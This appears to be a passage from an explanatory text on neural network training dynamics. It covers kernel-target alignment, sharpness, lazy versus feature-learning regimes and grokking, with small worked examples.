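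yᵀGy / (‖y‖² ‖G‖)

with the Frobenius norm of G. This quantity, the kernel-target alignment, is the cosine between G and the matrix yyᵀ. It is high when the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which gradient descent fits quickly. For the two-sample matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1, it is 0.95 for labels (1, 1) and 0.32 for labels (1, −1).

A Gram matrix can be highly aligned with the labels and still be poorly conditioned. An alignment of 1 would make G a multiple of yyᵀ, which is singular for more than one sample. Such a kernel would fit the labels y very quickly but could not fit most other labels.

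Jiang, Cohen and Li trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They ran gradient descent at several step sizes, stopping each run at about the same training loss. Larger steps led to higher alignment, and most of the gain came while the sharpness was falling back towards its limit.

| Average change in alignment per step | While sharpness fell | While sharpness rose |
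|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | +0.003 to +0.007 | −0.0014 to +0.0003 |
| Vision transformer | +0.0002 to +0.0007 | about −0.00004 |

To test whether falling sharpness causes the gain, they used a differential equation that follows the smoothed path of gradient descent by adding a penalty on sharpness to gradient flow. The equation reproduced the alignment they had measured. When they removed the penalty partway through training, the alignment was lower from then on than with the penalty.

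A two-layer network without activation functions shows one way this can happen. If the network starts with small weights, its outputs on the training set soon take the form cv, where c is the size of the output weights and v is a vector with one entry per sample. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix X, the Gram matrix is

G = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ

The first term depends only on the inputs and c, and it determines the largest eigenvalue in this setting. When the oscillation lowers that eigenvalue, c falls. The outputs cv are still close to the labels afterwards, so v must grow. If c² falls by 10%, the squared length of v rises by about 11%. The second term, which points along the labels, therefore becomes a larger part of G.

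Jiang, Cohen and Li found that yᵀG⁻¹y, suitably normalised, also dropped suddenly in these periods. Arora and colleagues had used this quantity to bound the error on new data. Their bound assumes that G stays nearly constant, so here the drop only suggests a lower error, but the measured test loss also improved.

### Delayed generalisation

In the experiments of Fort and colleagues, G changed most at the beginning of training. G can also stay nearly constant until the network has fitted its training data, and then change. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) use this later change to explain the delayed generalisation known as grokking. In their account, the network first fits the data with its initial kernel and learns useful features later.

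They give three conditions for the delay:

- The top eigenvectors of the initial kernel match the labels poorly.
- The dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test error fall together.
- Training starts in the lazy regime.

Kumar and colleagues support this account with experiments on MNIST, one-layer transformers and networks that learn from the outputs of another network.

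*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) divides training into a fast phase, which ends near the solution of the frozen kernel, and a slow drift along the surface of zero-error solutions. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, can drive the drift. Without it, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp.

The network f = uv with target 1 shows how different the two timescales can be. Starting from (u, v) = (3, 0), gradient flow halves the error in 0.077 units of time and reaches a solution with G close to 9.2. Adding the penalty 0.0005(u² + v²) to the loss makes u² − v² decay exponentially, halving every 347 units. The weights move along the hyperbola of solutions towards (1, 1), and G falls to about 2 while the training error stays near zero.

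In this case, G is almost constant during the fast phase, and the lazy theory correctly predicts that the training error vanishes. The predictions on new data improve because of the later change in G, which the lazy theory leaves out.

Weight decay is only part of the explanation, though. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight size often correlates with grokking but that the causal relationship is still unclear. Also, not every model switches abruptly from lazy training to feature learning. Huang and Deng say the sharpness of the transition depends on the model.

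### Leaving the lazy regime on purpose

If lazy training causes the delay, a network that learns features from the start should not show it. *Position* (2025) lists several ways to achieve this, all of which make the network's starting weights small relative to the function it has to learn:

- Start with smaller weights.
- Divide the network's output by a constant.
- Multiply the labels by a constant.
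- Scale down the inputs.

Kumar and colleagues found that such changes removed the delay in a range of settings. These changes reverse the rescaling that Chizat and colleagues used to make models lazy.

Smaller starting weights also slow the start of training. The network f = uv reaches the balanced solution (1, 1) from (0.1, 0) without weight decay, but its error takes about 40 times as long to halve as it does from (3, 0).

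Shrinking all the weights in a deep network may make the gradients in the early layers too small. The maximal-update scaling shrinks only the output weights.
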